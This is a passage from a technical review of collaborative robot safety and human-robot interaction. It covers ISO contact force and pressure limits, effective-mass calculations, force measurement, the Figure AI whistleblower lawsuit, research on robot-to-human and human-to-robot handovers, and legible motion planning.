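The two studies differ most on pressure. For sustained pressing on the forearm muscle, the Magdeburg value is less than a third of ISO's, and for the palm of the dominant hand it is 70 N/cm² against ISO's 260. At bony points such as the shin and the back of the hand, the studies nearly agree. Behrens and Pliske say they do not believe the Mainz figures represent people's pain thresholds, and recommend their own for future standards. They add that a South Korean study completed in 2019 got similar results to theirs.

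Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference in pressure, though it would normally be a reason to trust Mainz, which tested 100 people against 11 in Behrens and Pliske's comparison group. When Behrens and Pliske compared the forces at which the two groups felt pain, the difference was much smaller. If people in both cities felt pain at about the same force from the same kind of probe, then they were about equally sensitive, and the difference in pressure may come from how each team measured it. Mainz used a pressure-indicating film. Magdeburg used an electronic sensor foil and applied a blur filter to remove noise, which also flattens sharp peaks.

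If that is right, neither number is simply correct. A builder who checks a robot against the Mainz limit needs an instrument that measures pressure the way the Mainz film did. The lower Magdeburg limits would be the safer choice until someone settles the question, though they would slow many applications.

Han and colleagues went beyond a single threshold, measuring both the point where pain begins and the most pain a volunteer would bear, which gives some idea of what happens when a robot exceeds the limit. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a clinical trial specifically on impacts. Park and colleagues studied localised pressure in 2019, including how pain changes with the size of the contact and the distribution of pressure across it. Zanella and colleagues regard such studies as an advance on ISO's table because they measure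 impacts directly and describe the variation between people.

### Objections to the collision model

Even an accurate pain threshold may not protect people if the engineer converts it into the wrong speed. For this conversion, ISO's rule counts half the robot's moving mass, which Kirschner and colleagues found in 2021 can be too much or too little.

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much ISO's rule for effective mass lowers the permitted speed of one common arm, the Franka Emika Panda. The rule assigns the arm an effective mass of 5.5 kg when its gripper is empty. They computed its actual effective mass at points on a 5 cm grid, in 20 directions at each point. With those masses, the arm could on average strike a chest that is free to move at 1.55 m/s without exceeding ISO's limits, but ISO's rule permits only 57% of that speed. For a hand that is free to move, the rule lowers the permitted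 speed by only 10%, because the hand is so light that the robot's mass hardly matters.

Computing the true mass every time requires an accurate model of the arm and its load, and the controller has to know the direction of the contact before it happens. Many small companies prefer to assume a fixed worst case. If the system cannot tell which part of the body it might hit, that worst case is the face, and the Panda has to slow to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if it could also trap somebody. Much more of this lost speed comes from not knowing where the person is than from the half-mass rule.

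The more serious objection is that ISO's formula uses the same mass for a hand whether it is trapped or free to move away. With the sustained limit of 140 N, the formula allows the 10 kg robot to move at 0.68 m/s. If the hand is trapped against a bench, the peak force at that speed is nearly 590 N.

The formula still gives a dangerous result if someone applies it literally in the wrong place, but there are two reasonable points in its defence. First, ISO now requires builders to measure the forces, and a proper measurement at the bench would expose the mistake. Second, it would be wasteful to treat every contact as if it trapped the person. Zanella and colleagues criticise other researchers for doing this because, in their example, it cuts the average speed permitted near a hand to about a quarter.

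It also explains how careful people can read the same document and reach different risk assessments, a problem Kirschner and colleagues examined in a 2022 paper. For the same hand on the same bench, an engineer could justify a speed of 0.68 m/s by treating the hand as free, 0.32 m/s by treating it as trapped and applying the impact limit, or 0.16 m/s by treating it as trapped and applying the sustained limit. Zanella and colleagues cite the paper as warning that such ambiguities can lead builders to underestimate hazards.

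All of these arguments are about collisions. An assembler who drives screws into a housing while the robot holds it feels the robot push back several hundred times a day without any collision. Zanella and colleagues note that the standards offer little help with this kind of contact. Repeated loading could strain muscles and joints even if no single push comes near the pain threshold, and a test that presses each body point a few times would not reveal this strain.

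### Measuring a real robot

In 2023 ISO published ISO/PAS 5672, which describes how to measure contact forces and pressures. The basic instrument is a force sensor mounted behind a spring. The tester picks a spring that matches the stiffness of the relevant body region, covers it with a rubbery pad that simulates soft tissue, and lays a pressure-sensitive film on top. Then the tester puts the device where a hand could be, runs the robot at its working speed and compares the readings with the limits.

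The force reading depends heavily on how the tester mounts the device. A device bolted to a bench behaves like a trapped hand. If the 10 kg robot hit it at 1.4 m/s, the speed that the formula allows for a free hand, it would read nearly 1,200 N, while the force on a real hand that could swing away would be about 280 N. The tester therefore has to correct for recoil or let the device move, and needs to know whether a hand in that workplace would be trapped or free to move.

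The method doesn't cover some dangers. The device doesn't measure heat, so a soldering iron could pass the test, and it can't show whether an edge would cut. The hard probe in the Magdeburg tests had edges rounded to a radius of 2 mm, and Behrens and Pliske describe the pressure limits as meant for "semi-sharp" surfaces. The volunteers in those tests never felt a shape like a bare screwdriver tip, so applying the limits to one goes beyond the evidence. The eyes have no limit to test against because the robot must never touch them. The builder needs a guard, a cover or a different tool for all of these dangers.

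Testers can also measure only the contacts they think of. A robot may pass at twelve points around a fixture and still pinch a thumb at one nobody tested.

### Accident records and the Figure AI lawsuit

Accident records are poorly suited to checking how well the force limits protect people. Employers in the United States, for example, must report a work injury to the federal safety regulator if it results in death, hospitalization or the loss of a limb, finger or eye. A forearm bruised by a cobot doesn't meet that threshold, yet bruises are what ISO's limits are supposed to prevent. The severe cases can show that robots still crush and kill people, but they can't be used to assess the limits unless the reports record whether the robot was part of a collaborative application, how fast it was moving and whether somebody had bypassed a safety function.

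Even if an injury report recorded that a cobot had broken a worker's finger, the limit might be too high, or the builder might never have measured the force at that spot. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of hours people spend within reach of these robots, which sales figures don't include. A low count of cobot injuries is therefore weak evidence that the limits are right.

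Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He says he warned them that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (quoted in Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the filing, the complaint bases this on tests in which the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force to fracture a skull.

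These are allegations. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit the claims in court. As of early December 2026, no part of the case had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure has retired the robot in question, the Figure 02. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), dated 30 September, says the fleet was no longer worth maintaining as the newer model took over, and describes sending robots into molten steel at a Finnish foundry. That may make it harder for anyone to repeat the alleged tests on the same model.

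Even if Gruendel proves the measurements, they would show less about safety limits than the headline suggests. Many ordinary factory robots could fracture a skull, which is why they work behind fences. The safety of a robot near people depends on whether its safety functions reliably keep it from using that strength on them. A peak force from an impact test can't establish that without the speed, settings and safeguards in place at the time. ISO's table wouldn't establish it for a home robot either, because ISO 10218 does not cover household use.

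## What makes a handover work?

A robot can keep every contact under ISO's limits and still fail at a handover, by dropping the screwdriver on the assembler's foot or keeping its gripper closed while the assembler tugs. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, divides a handover at the moment when the receiver first touches the object. Before that moment, the partners settle what to hand over, when and where, and the giver holds the object out. Afterwards, the receiver takes the weight and the giver lets go. People usually need about 1.2 seconds for a handover, according to earlier measurements cited in *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022). Robots are much slower, and most of their failures come from bad timing.

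### Agreeing to exchange

A handover can start because the receiver needs an object, as when a mechanic under a car asks for a spanner, or because the giver wants the receiver to do something with it. Either way, both partners have to know that an exchange is under way. People show this with words, gaze and posture. When a robot arm is holding a bottle, it is harder to tell whether it is offering the bottle or carrying it somewhere else.

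In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (2011), Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues describe how handovers went wrong when their robot HERB handed out drinks at a public demonstration. HERB picked up a bottle, turned towards the visitors with the bottle already held out, played the words "Please take the drink" and waited ten seconds for someone to pull it. In 147 attempts, newcomers took the bottle 29 times. They pulled too early 15 of those times and needed prompting from the demonstrator 7 times, so only 7 handovers went as planned. In most of the other attempts the demonstrator took the bottle, and in 28 nobody did.

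The team then showed 50 people 15 pictures of a simulated HERB with a drink, each in a different pose, and asked what the robot was doing. An extended arm was the strongest sign of handing over, well ahead of a tilted bottle. In another experiment with 24 people, the researchers varied the offering pose and the carrying pose before it. Some participants watched the robot approach, while others were busy with a computer task. A clear contrast between the two poses helped most. When HERB carried the bottle close to its body and extended its arm only at the end, people stopped grabbing too early. At the bench, the arm should therefore keep the screwdriver tucked in until the gripper is ready to open.

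An assembler with both hands in the housing cannot take a part, however clearly the robot offers it. The robot in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) brings parts to a person who is building a birdhouse. It adapts its timing for starting the handover, beginning the transfer and completing it, and it can offer the part to the person's left, middle or right.

The robot can also put the object on the table, which Ortenzi and colleagues call an indirect handover. This lets the receiver choose when and how to pick the object up, though a direct handover can save them some movement. Nearly all the robotics research they reviewed deals with direct handovers, which is a pity, because a table removes the hardest decision in the process. The table takes the weight, so the gripper can open whatever the person's hand is doing. The arm can also withdraw before the assembler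 reaches in, so no contact is needed. For a routine screwdriver, a holder on the bench is probably the better default. A direct handover makes more sense when there is no free surface within reach or when the person can't look away from the work.

### Choosing where to hold the object

The giver's grasp determines which part of the object the receiver can take. In *On the choice of grasp type and location* (2019), Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues had 17 pairs of people handle 17 objects and classified 5,202 grasps from video. One member of each pair first used the objects alone, then passed them to the other, who either set each object down on a box or used it for its normal purpose.

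When people used a screwdriver themselves, they always took it by the handle. When they passed it to a partner, they held the handle in 60.8% of cases if the partner only had to set it down, and in 21.6% if the partner had to use it. For a key, the share fell from 84.3% to 5.9%. Givers also used their fingertips more and their whole hand less, which leaves more of the object free.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because its rules stopped people from shifting an object within the hand or turning it with the other hand. Even so, about one giver in five blocked the screwdriver's handle when the partner needed it. A robot that always grips the shaft would avoid this problem by leaving the handle free.

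A fixed rule works for one screwdriver but not for a mixed set of tools, which people hold in different ways. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026) use an image-generating model to produce pictures of a hand using the tool. The robot compares these with its camera's view of the receiver's hand, picks the closest match and turns the tool to suit. Twelve people tested the system on a legged robot with five tools, including a screwdriver and a hammer. They could use the tool without any adjustment in 16 of 60 handovers, compared with 6 of 60 for an earlier method based on which parts of a tool people are likely to grasp. The other 44 handovers with the new system needed adjustment or failed. Participants' ratings of how soon they could use the screwdriver did not differ meaningfully between the methods.

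### Reaching

When one person hands an object to another, their hands usually meet about midway between them. The receiver starts reaching before the giver has finished, so the receiver has to predict where the object will end up.

The giver's gaze may be one of the things that help a handover work. Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, first filmed 120 handovers of a water bottle between people. In 68% of them, the giver looked at the place where the exchange would happen, and in another 13% the giver also looked up at the receiver's face near the end. They programmed both patterns into a PR2, a humanoid robot on wheels with a movable head, and added a third in which the head stayed pointed at the floor. They tested the robot with 102 people, each of whom saw two of the three patterns, and analysed the data from 96.

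The robot's movement took 2.02 seconds. When its head turned towards the handover spot, people reached for the bottle at 1.91 seconds on average, just before the arm stopped. When the head faced the floor, they reached at 2.54 seconds. When the robot finished by looking at the person's face, they reached at 2.26 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either of the other times. More people preferred this last version, but the preference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In a follow-up, *Impacts of robot head gaze on robot to human handovers* (2015), receivers found a robot more likeable when it looked at their face.

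Saving 0.6 seconds per handover would help at a workbench, but the benefit may not last. The figures come from each person's first handover with the robot, and people reached earlier the second time. Moon and colleagues suspect that experienced users might ignore the robot's head, and twelve participants wrote that they had noticed no difference between the patterns. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* (Admoni and colleagues, 2014) points out that a handover draws attention to the robot's hand and away from its eyes. Most cobots have no head, and this evidence is a weak reason to add one.

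Reaching earlier isn't always better. Moon and colleagues warn that someone who grasps the object before the gripper is ready to open may pull hard on it. If a cue makes people reach earlier, the gripper therefore needs to be ready to open by the time they grasp the object.

People's hands follow a slight curve when they pass something, so Calvert and colleagues tested whether the path of a robot's arm affects a handover. They compared four paths on a Franka Emika Panda arm. One was a straight line with the smoothest possible changes in acceleration, and the other three were curves, including an ellipse fitted to recordings of people. Each of 32 participants received three objects by each path. They found no significant difference between the paths in when people reached, when the gripper released the object, or how people answered any of ten survey questions on matters such as safety and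 naturalness. Many participants said they couldn't tell the paths apart.

The timings suggest that the shape of the path hardly mattered because participants were waiting for the arm to stop. The arm's joints were too slow to complete the reach in less than four seconds, and participants began to move their hands after 4.15 to 4.28 seconds on average. The end point also varied by only 3 cm in each direction, so participants had little to predict. The study is good evidence that the shape of the path hardly matters for a slow arm that always goes to nearly the same place. It provides little evidence about a faster arm with several possible destinations, which is the case that research on legible motion addresses.

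A bench robot that slows for the last metre may well resemble Calvert's arm more than Moon's, and the assembler will often wait for it to stop.

### Contact and the transfer of weight

Once the receiver touches the object, both hands share its weight. In *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) had 18 people, in pairs, pass weighted objects to each other while sensors measured two forces in each hand. Grip force is how hard the fingers squeeze. Load force is the share of the weight that the hand supports, plus any pull from the other person.

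Friction links the two forces. If two fingers hold an object from opposite sides, each must squeeze with a force G that satisfies

**G ≥ L / 2c**

where L is the load and c is the coefficient of friction. For example, a 1 kg housing weighs about 10 N. If c is 0.5, the giver must squeeze with at least 10 N to hold it alone, but 5 N is enough once the receiver carries half of the weight.

Ortenzi and colleagues report from the study that people's grip force changes linearly with load force, except when one of the two people is carrying very little. The giver squeezes a little harder than necessary so that the object doesn't slip. According to Medina, Duvallet and colleagues (2016) in *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, the giver is responsible for keeping the object safe, and the receiver sets the pace by taking the weight faster or more slowly.

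Engineers can copy the giver's part directly with a controller that measures the load on the gripper and loosens the grip in proportion as the load falls. *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers* (Chan, 2012) describes such a controller on a PR2 robot and reports a user study in which it made handovers more efficient and intuitive than existing controllers did. Moon and colleagues used a version of it to hand over bottles in their gaze experiment, and nobody dropped one.

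People also use their eyes at this stage. Ortenzi and colleagues cite experiments in which givers let go faster when the receiver's hand approached faster, and others in which givers relied mainly on sight to notice that an object was falling. A controller that measures only the load lacks this visual information. It also depends on the receiver lifting the object. If the assembler pulls the screwdriver sideways, the robot still carries most of the tool's weight, so its grip stays tight.

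### Deciding when to let go

Mistakes are hardest to undo at release. The object falls if the gripper opens too early, and the receiver pulls harder if it opens too late. The pulling forces can be small. In one experiment described below, they averaged under 5 N, far below ISO's limit for the hand. The greater danger is that the assembler's hand may jerk back with a screwdriver in it when the object suddenly comes free. ISO's contact limits do not address that movement, or a dropped housing that lands on a foot.

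In Scheidemann and colleagues' study, 76% of participants said they were unsure when the robot would release the tool it was handing them. The system did not signal release and had no explicit strategy for it.

#### Why a simple threshold fails

The simplest release rule opens the gripper once the force on the object passes a set value. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, tested one such rule with a threshold of 1 N, about the weight of a small apple. They also tested a rule that opens the gripper when the receiver appears to carry at least 80% of the object's weight or, if the object is very light, lifts with at least 0.5 N.

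Both rules can mistake a touch for a grasp. If the back of someone's hand bumps a bottle from below, the sensor in the robot's wrist registers the same drop in load as when a person grips the bottle and begins to lift. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a hard bump can exceed a gentle lift. The weight rule also requires more force for heavier objects. A toothbrush needs only a 0.5 N nudge, while a 1 kg object needs a deliberate upward pull of about 8 N.

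#### Probing the grasp

Li and colleagues' solution is to move the object slightly and measure how the hand responds. A palm under a bottle pushes back when the gripper moves down, but offers no resistance when it moves up. A hand around the bottle resists both movements. Their model therefore estimates a separate resistance for each direction. In slightly tidied form:

**f = −a u when the gripper tries to move up**
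**f = −b u when the gripper tries to move down**

Here u is the controller's target vertical speed, f is the vertical force from the person's hand, and a and b are the two resistances. When the person touches the object from below, b is large and a is close to zero, while a firm grasp makes both well above zero.

The software estimates a and b from the latest 200 readings, which cover one second. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best guess. If the gripper has so far moved only down, the range for a remains wide because the readings contain no evidence about it. Ten times a second, the software compares 11 positions up to 2 cm above or below the gripper and picks the one that should narrow the ranges most, with a penalty for larger movements. The gripper opens only when the model predicts, with 99% confidence, that the hand could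 support half the object's weight and also push with 0.5 N both upwards and downwards.

Twelve people tested the probing method and the two threshold rules. With each method, every person received 10 objects from a set of 30 rigid ones. Three experts who did not know which method was in use judged from video whether the person had a firm grasp when the robot let go. The probing method succeeded in 97.5% of its 120 handovers, the 1 N rule in 67.5% and the weight rule in 65.0%. In most of the failures with the 1 N rule, the robot let go too early. With the weight rule, it dropped light objects and sometimes failed to release heavy ones at all.

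The participants wore blindfolds, which affects how far these figures apply elsewhere. Li and colleagues wanted to test the robot's decision to release without letting people compensate for a bad one, and they compare the participants to a mechanic working under a vehicle. Simple rules work much better when people can see. Calvert's robot also used forces at the gripper to detect a grasp, and only one of its 385 handovers failed, because the participant used the wrong hand. However, its three objects were easy to hold. An assembler who reaches for a screwdriver while looking at the housing is somewhere between the two cases.

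Although the robot dropped about a third of the objects under the 1 N rule, participants rated the rule slightly better than probing on standard questionnaires for workload (28.9 against 34.6, where lower is better) and usability (67.9 against 63.5). Li and colleagues regard the scores as comparable. One participant complained that the probing method sometimes took too long to check, and people may have cared more about speed because a dropped object had no consequences for them. In a factory, one handover a minute adds up to 480 in an eight-hour shift. At the measured rates, 12 of those would fail with probing and 156 with the 1 N rule.

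The method measures only vertical forces, so a strong sideways push can create enough friction to look like a grasp. It also assumes a rigid object, which would exclude a cable or a cloth.

#### Learning when to release

In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (Marra, Berti and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy controls when the humanoid robot ergoCub releases a box it holds in both hands. The team built the policy by further training NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model with three billion parameters, on handovers with 8 people. In these handovers, an operator controlled the robot remotely and opened its hands about a second after the person announced a genuine pull. The team also included misleading contacts, such as pulls in the wrong direction.

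The policy receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and readings from touch sensors on eight fingertips. GR00T computes new movements too slowly to use every touch reading, so a separate small network compresses the last 0.9 seconds of readings into 24 numbers. This history lets the policy distinguish a brief tug from a sustained pull of the same strength.

The researchers first compared this policy with one that received only the current forces, not past ones. They tested both on 10 recordings of shakes, taps and pushes in the wrong direction, none of which they had used in training. The policy without history crossed the threshold for opening the hands 51 times, compared with 3 times for the policy with history. This test couldn't show whether the robot releases the box when it should, because a policy that never let go would have scored zero. A separate experiment with people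 showed that it does.

Ten new participants each did 10 trials with three versions of the system. The robot was supposed to release the box in half the trials, and in the other half to hold on for 30 seconds while the participant touched, gripped or briefly tugged the box. Besides touch history, the researchers tested the effect of compliance, which means the arms give way when someone pushes or pulls them.

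| Result | Touch history and compliance | Compliance only | Touch history only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 93% | 54% | 82% |
| Released within 2.8 s of a genuine pull | 92% | 45% | 80% |
| Median delay before release | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull by the person | 4.07 N | 4.67 N | 4.74 N |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Touch history accounts for most of the improvement in reliability. Without it, the policy had to infer a pull from images and joint positions alone, and compliant arms move whenever somebody leans on the box. That version held on correctly in only one of the ten trials where the participant gripped the box without pulling. Compliance mainly made the exchange smoother. When the arms were stiff, participants sometimes pulled the box out before the hands had finished opening, and 4% of those trials ended with a dropped box.

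The full system released the box correctly in 49 of 50 trials but wrongly let go in 6 of the 50 trials in which it should have held on. Four of those six involved short, sharp pulls, though one of these pulls lasted about two seconds, so the participant was arguably asking for the box. An ordinary shift would contain far fewer misleading contacts than these deliberately difficult trials, but a gripper that opens after a tug is still a poor choice for holding heavy objects that could fall on someone's feet.

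The robot also takes 1.70 seconds to let go, which is longer than two people need for a whole handover. Some of this delay comes from the training, in which the operator waited about a second before each release. A shorter wait would give the policy less evidence for telling a tug from a pull.

#### A grasp is not always a request

The two studies differ on what should open the gripper. In Li and colleagues' method, a firm grasp by the person is enough to open it. Marra and colleagues count it as an error if the robot lets go when the person has gripped the box but hasn't pulled.

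Both rules make sense for the objects they were designed for, and the bench job needs both. When the robot offers the screwdriver, a firm grip on the handle almost certainly means that the assembler wants it, and waiting for a long pull would be annoying. But when the robot holds the housing steady, the assembler will grip it firmly many times without wanting the robot to let go. Under Li's test, the robot would release the housing as soon as somebody braced it with one hand. Even a sustained pull may be part of the work. The release rule therefore has to depend on the stage of the task, which force readings alone can't identify. For a scripted job, an engineer can switch release off except during a handover. A learned policy would need to learn this distinction in training or get it from a separate program that tracks the task.

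### When the person gives

At the end of the job, the assembler hands the screwdriver back to the robot. The robot has to decide when to reach and where to grip, and the person decides when to let go. Researchers have studied handovers from person to robot less than those from robot to person.

Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, studied when a robot arm should start reaching for an object that a person is handing to it. A chime told each of 20 participants to pick up a bottle and hand it to the arm, and a model trained on recordings of people recognised the movement from camera data. Across 800 handovers, the researchers varied when the arm started moving, from about 2.4 to 6.0 seconds after the chime. The participants' ratings suggested that 3.38 seconds was the best delay.

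That number shouldn't be used directly in a controller because it includes the time people took to react to the chime and pick up the bottle. This extra time probably explains much of the contrast that Leusmann and colleagues draw with the 0.43 to 0.63 seconds preferred when people receive objects from robots. At 3.38 seconds, the person usually had the bottle in hand and was still moving it towards the robot, so people want the robot to start before they have finished reaching. The arm in this study then took another 4.62 seconds to arrive, which made an early start especially valuable.

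The earlier the robot starts, the more often it will react to a movement that wasn't an offer. Leusmann's model classified 92.8% of video frames correctly. At 30 frames a second, that means about two errors a second on average, so the software has to wait until it has classified several frames the same way before it moves the arm.

The robot must then close its gripper on the screwdriver without closing it on the assembler's fingers. The fingers hide part of the tool from the camera, which makes both harder to locate. Ortenzi and colleagues describe systems that sort the visible hand into one of several common grasps and choose the robot's approach to match. This works for familiar grasps but can miss an unusual one. The gripper's closing force must therefore be limited as a backup, because closing on a finger is a clamping contact. It also helps people to know when the gripper will close.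 Leusmann and colleagues added a sound to the closing because participants had been unsure of its timing.

The assembler may also change their mind, for example if they hold out the screwdriver and then notice a loose screw. Leusmann's arm followed a preset path to a fixed point and closed its gripper there, so that kind of system would carry on even if the assembler pulled the screwdriver back. Ortenzi and colleagues cite a system that uses new camera images to replan its grasp as the person's hand moves. They also cite an experiment in which an arm that adapted its reach was judged better on predictability and aggressiveness than one that followed a preset path. The same approach could let the arm back off when the person withdraws their hand.

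Once the gripper has closed, the camera helps little, and the robot has to sense whether the person is still holding on. Ortenzi and colleagues report that the faster a robot pulls back after grasping, the larger the forces between it and the giver, possibly because the giver has no time to let go. A robot that closes its gripper, pauses and withdraws only when the resistance has gone would avoid most of these forces. If the resistance continues, the gripper should open again and leave the screwdriver with the assembler.

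## Can a robot's movement show what it is about to do?

The people in Calvert's handover experiment could wait for the arm to stop, because it always went to nearly the same place. An arm with several possible destinations is harder to work beside. Suppose a bench has a tray of short screws on the left and a tray of long ones on the right, and the robot fetches whichever the next step needs. An assembler who can tell early which tray the arm is heading for can get the matching part ready or keep their hand out of the way. Gaze and pose can help in a handover, but most factory arms have no face, and the assembler can see the arm's path whether or not it has one.

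### Predictable and legible motion

In 2013, the roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two properties of movement that their field had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and confidently.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write in a diary out of habit and with little effort, and their handwriting looks the way their friends would expect. They write more carefully when somebody else has to read it.

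If the trays are far apart, a direct reach is both predictable and legible. If they are close together, direct reaches for the left and right trays start out almost the same. An assembler who already knows that the arm is fetching long screws sees the motion they expected, but one who doesn't know learns little about where it is going until it is well on its way. An early swing to the right would show that the arm is heading for the right-hand tray, but few people would expect a robot to take that route.

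### A model of the observer

To plan a legible path, the robot's software needs a model of how people guess goals. Dragan and Srinivasa base theirs on psychology experiments suggesting that people, even infants, expect others to move efficiently towards what they want. The model gives each path a score, with lower scores for more efficient paths. The score can be the path's length, but Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use the squared speed added up over the movement, which favours smooth, direct reaches. The most predictable path is the one with the lowest score.

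Partway through a movement, the modelled observer judges each possible goal G as follows:

1. Take the cost of the path so far, C, and add V_G(Q), the cost of the cheapest way to reach G from the hand's current position Q.
2. Subtract V_G(S), the cost of the cheapest way to reach G from the start S. The result is the detour the robot would have made if G were its goal: D_G = C + V_G(Q) − V_G(S).
3. Give the goal a weight that shrinks as the detour grows, p(G) e^(−λ D_G). Here p(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the arm moved, and λ is the rationality coefficient, which sets how strongly the observer expects efficient movement.
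4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

The exact calculation must include every route the arm might still take. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it using only the lowest-cost route, and they treat λ as part of the cost.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* during the movement:

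**L = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt**

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, when the observer most needs the information. A simple choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. An optimiser starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction raises the score. This bends the path away from the other goal, even though nobody programs the optimiser to exaggerate.

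### A worked example

Suppose the hand starts at the origin and the trays are at (−0.2, 1) and (0.2, 1), in metres. The cost is path length, λ is 10 per metre, and both trays seem equally likely at first. With these numbers, each extra 7 cm of detour roughly halves a tray's odds.

Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand tray, the hand is at (0.1, 0.5). The detour is zero if the robot is going to the right-hand tray and 7.3 cm if it is going to the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand tray a probability of about 68%.

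If the path instead bends out through (0.25, 0.5), in two straight pieces that each take half the time, the detour at the bend is 4 cm for the right-hand tray and 21 cm for the left-hand one. The observer then gives the right-hand tray a probability of about 85%, and the whole path is only about 4% longer than the straight one.

| Progress | Straight path: probability of the right-hand tray | Bowed path: probability of the right-hand tray |
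|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 56% | 65% |
| Halfway | 68% | 85% |
| Three quarters | 85% | 92% |
| At the tray | 98% | 98% |

With f(t) = T − t, bowing the path raises the legibility score from 0.62 to 0.70. At 0.32 m/s, the contact speed limit for a hand that the bench could trap, the straight path takes about 3.2 seconds and the observer reaches 85% after 2.4 seconds. On the bowed path, the observer reaches 85% after about 1.75 seconds. The movement takes 0.13 seconds longer, but the assembler knows the goal more than 0.6 seconds sooner.

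### Limiting the exaggeration

The score alone sets no sensible limit on how far the path should bow out. In the worked example, a path that bowed out as far as (1, 0.5) would raise the halfway figure to 97%, but it would be twice as long as the straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with their cost function and two goals, the optimiser can keep raising the score by moving the path further out.

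Someone watching such a path might reasonably think the robot was broken. The model can't represent that doubt because it divides all of the probability among the goals on its list, leaving none for "neither tray".

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) cap the cost of the robot's path because they trust their model only for paths that are not too surprising. They call the permitted paths a trust region. The model can't be used to work out where the edge of that region should be, so researchers have to find it by testing people.

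### Testing the model on people

The 2014 paper reports the experiments behind both ideas. To test the distinction between predictable and legible motion, the researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, the two-armed robot HERB or a person with their head cropped out reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants first imagined the reach, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched what they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

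On a score that combined speed and correctness, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable paths 5.73, a small but statistically significant difference. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better by 0.8 points on average, except with HERB, whose legible path people found at least as predictable as the direct one.

In a follow-up, five people each expected HERB to move in a different way. One thought its large hand would have to go round the other object to avoid knocking it over, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a practical weakness of the model, which depends on what the observer considers efficient. A worker who has never seen a particular arm move may have only a vague idea of what is efficient for it.

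The trust-region experiment used the moving dot and seven paths, from the most predictable to one with a very loose cap on cost. Dragan and Srinivasa had 297 responses after removing people who failed an attention check or left answers incomplete. Legibility rose as they loosened the cap, peaked at a middle value and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall after the peak, but it did not fall significantly.

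The timing of the answers suggested why, since with the loosest cap people tended either to answer almost at once or to wait until the end. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal, rate their confidence and say whether the dot might be heading for neither object. People were more confident and more accurate with the middle path than with either extreme, and those who saw the most exaggerated path were more inclined to answer "neither". The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people comes from this smaller follow-up, as the main experiment supports only the weaker claim that exaggeration stops helping after a point.

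### A shared task

Working beside a robot is harder than stopping a video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable, legible and functional motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything but takes no account of the observer. In the main test order, the two possible cups stood close together.

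People identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. They took by far the longest with functional motion, and one participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up. The comparison with functional motion is somewhat unfair, because the researchers generated several functional paths and picked the least legible one.

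The whole task took about as long with legible motion as with predictable motion. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some participants identified the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. Seeing a cue early will not help an assembler much if they doubt it.

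In an easier order, where the cups stood further apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion. The researchers also gave all the movements the same duration, so the hand moved faster along the longer legible path. A robot already moving at its contact limit can't speed up, although the worked example suggests that a modest bow in the path would add little time.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the direct reach, which contradicts the model. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people called the motion natural because it had made their job easier. When 16 people watched online with no task to do, they chose the direct reach as closer to what they had expected about 70% of the time. Workers' answers about whether a robot moves predictably may therefore depend more on how easy it is to work with than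 on what they expected it to do.

### What the observer can see

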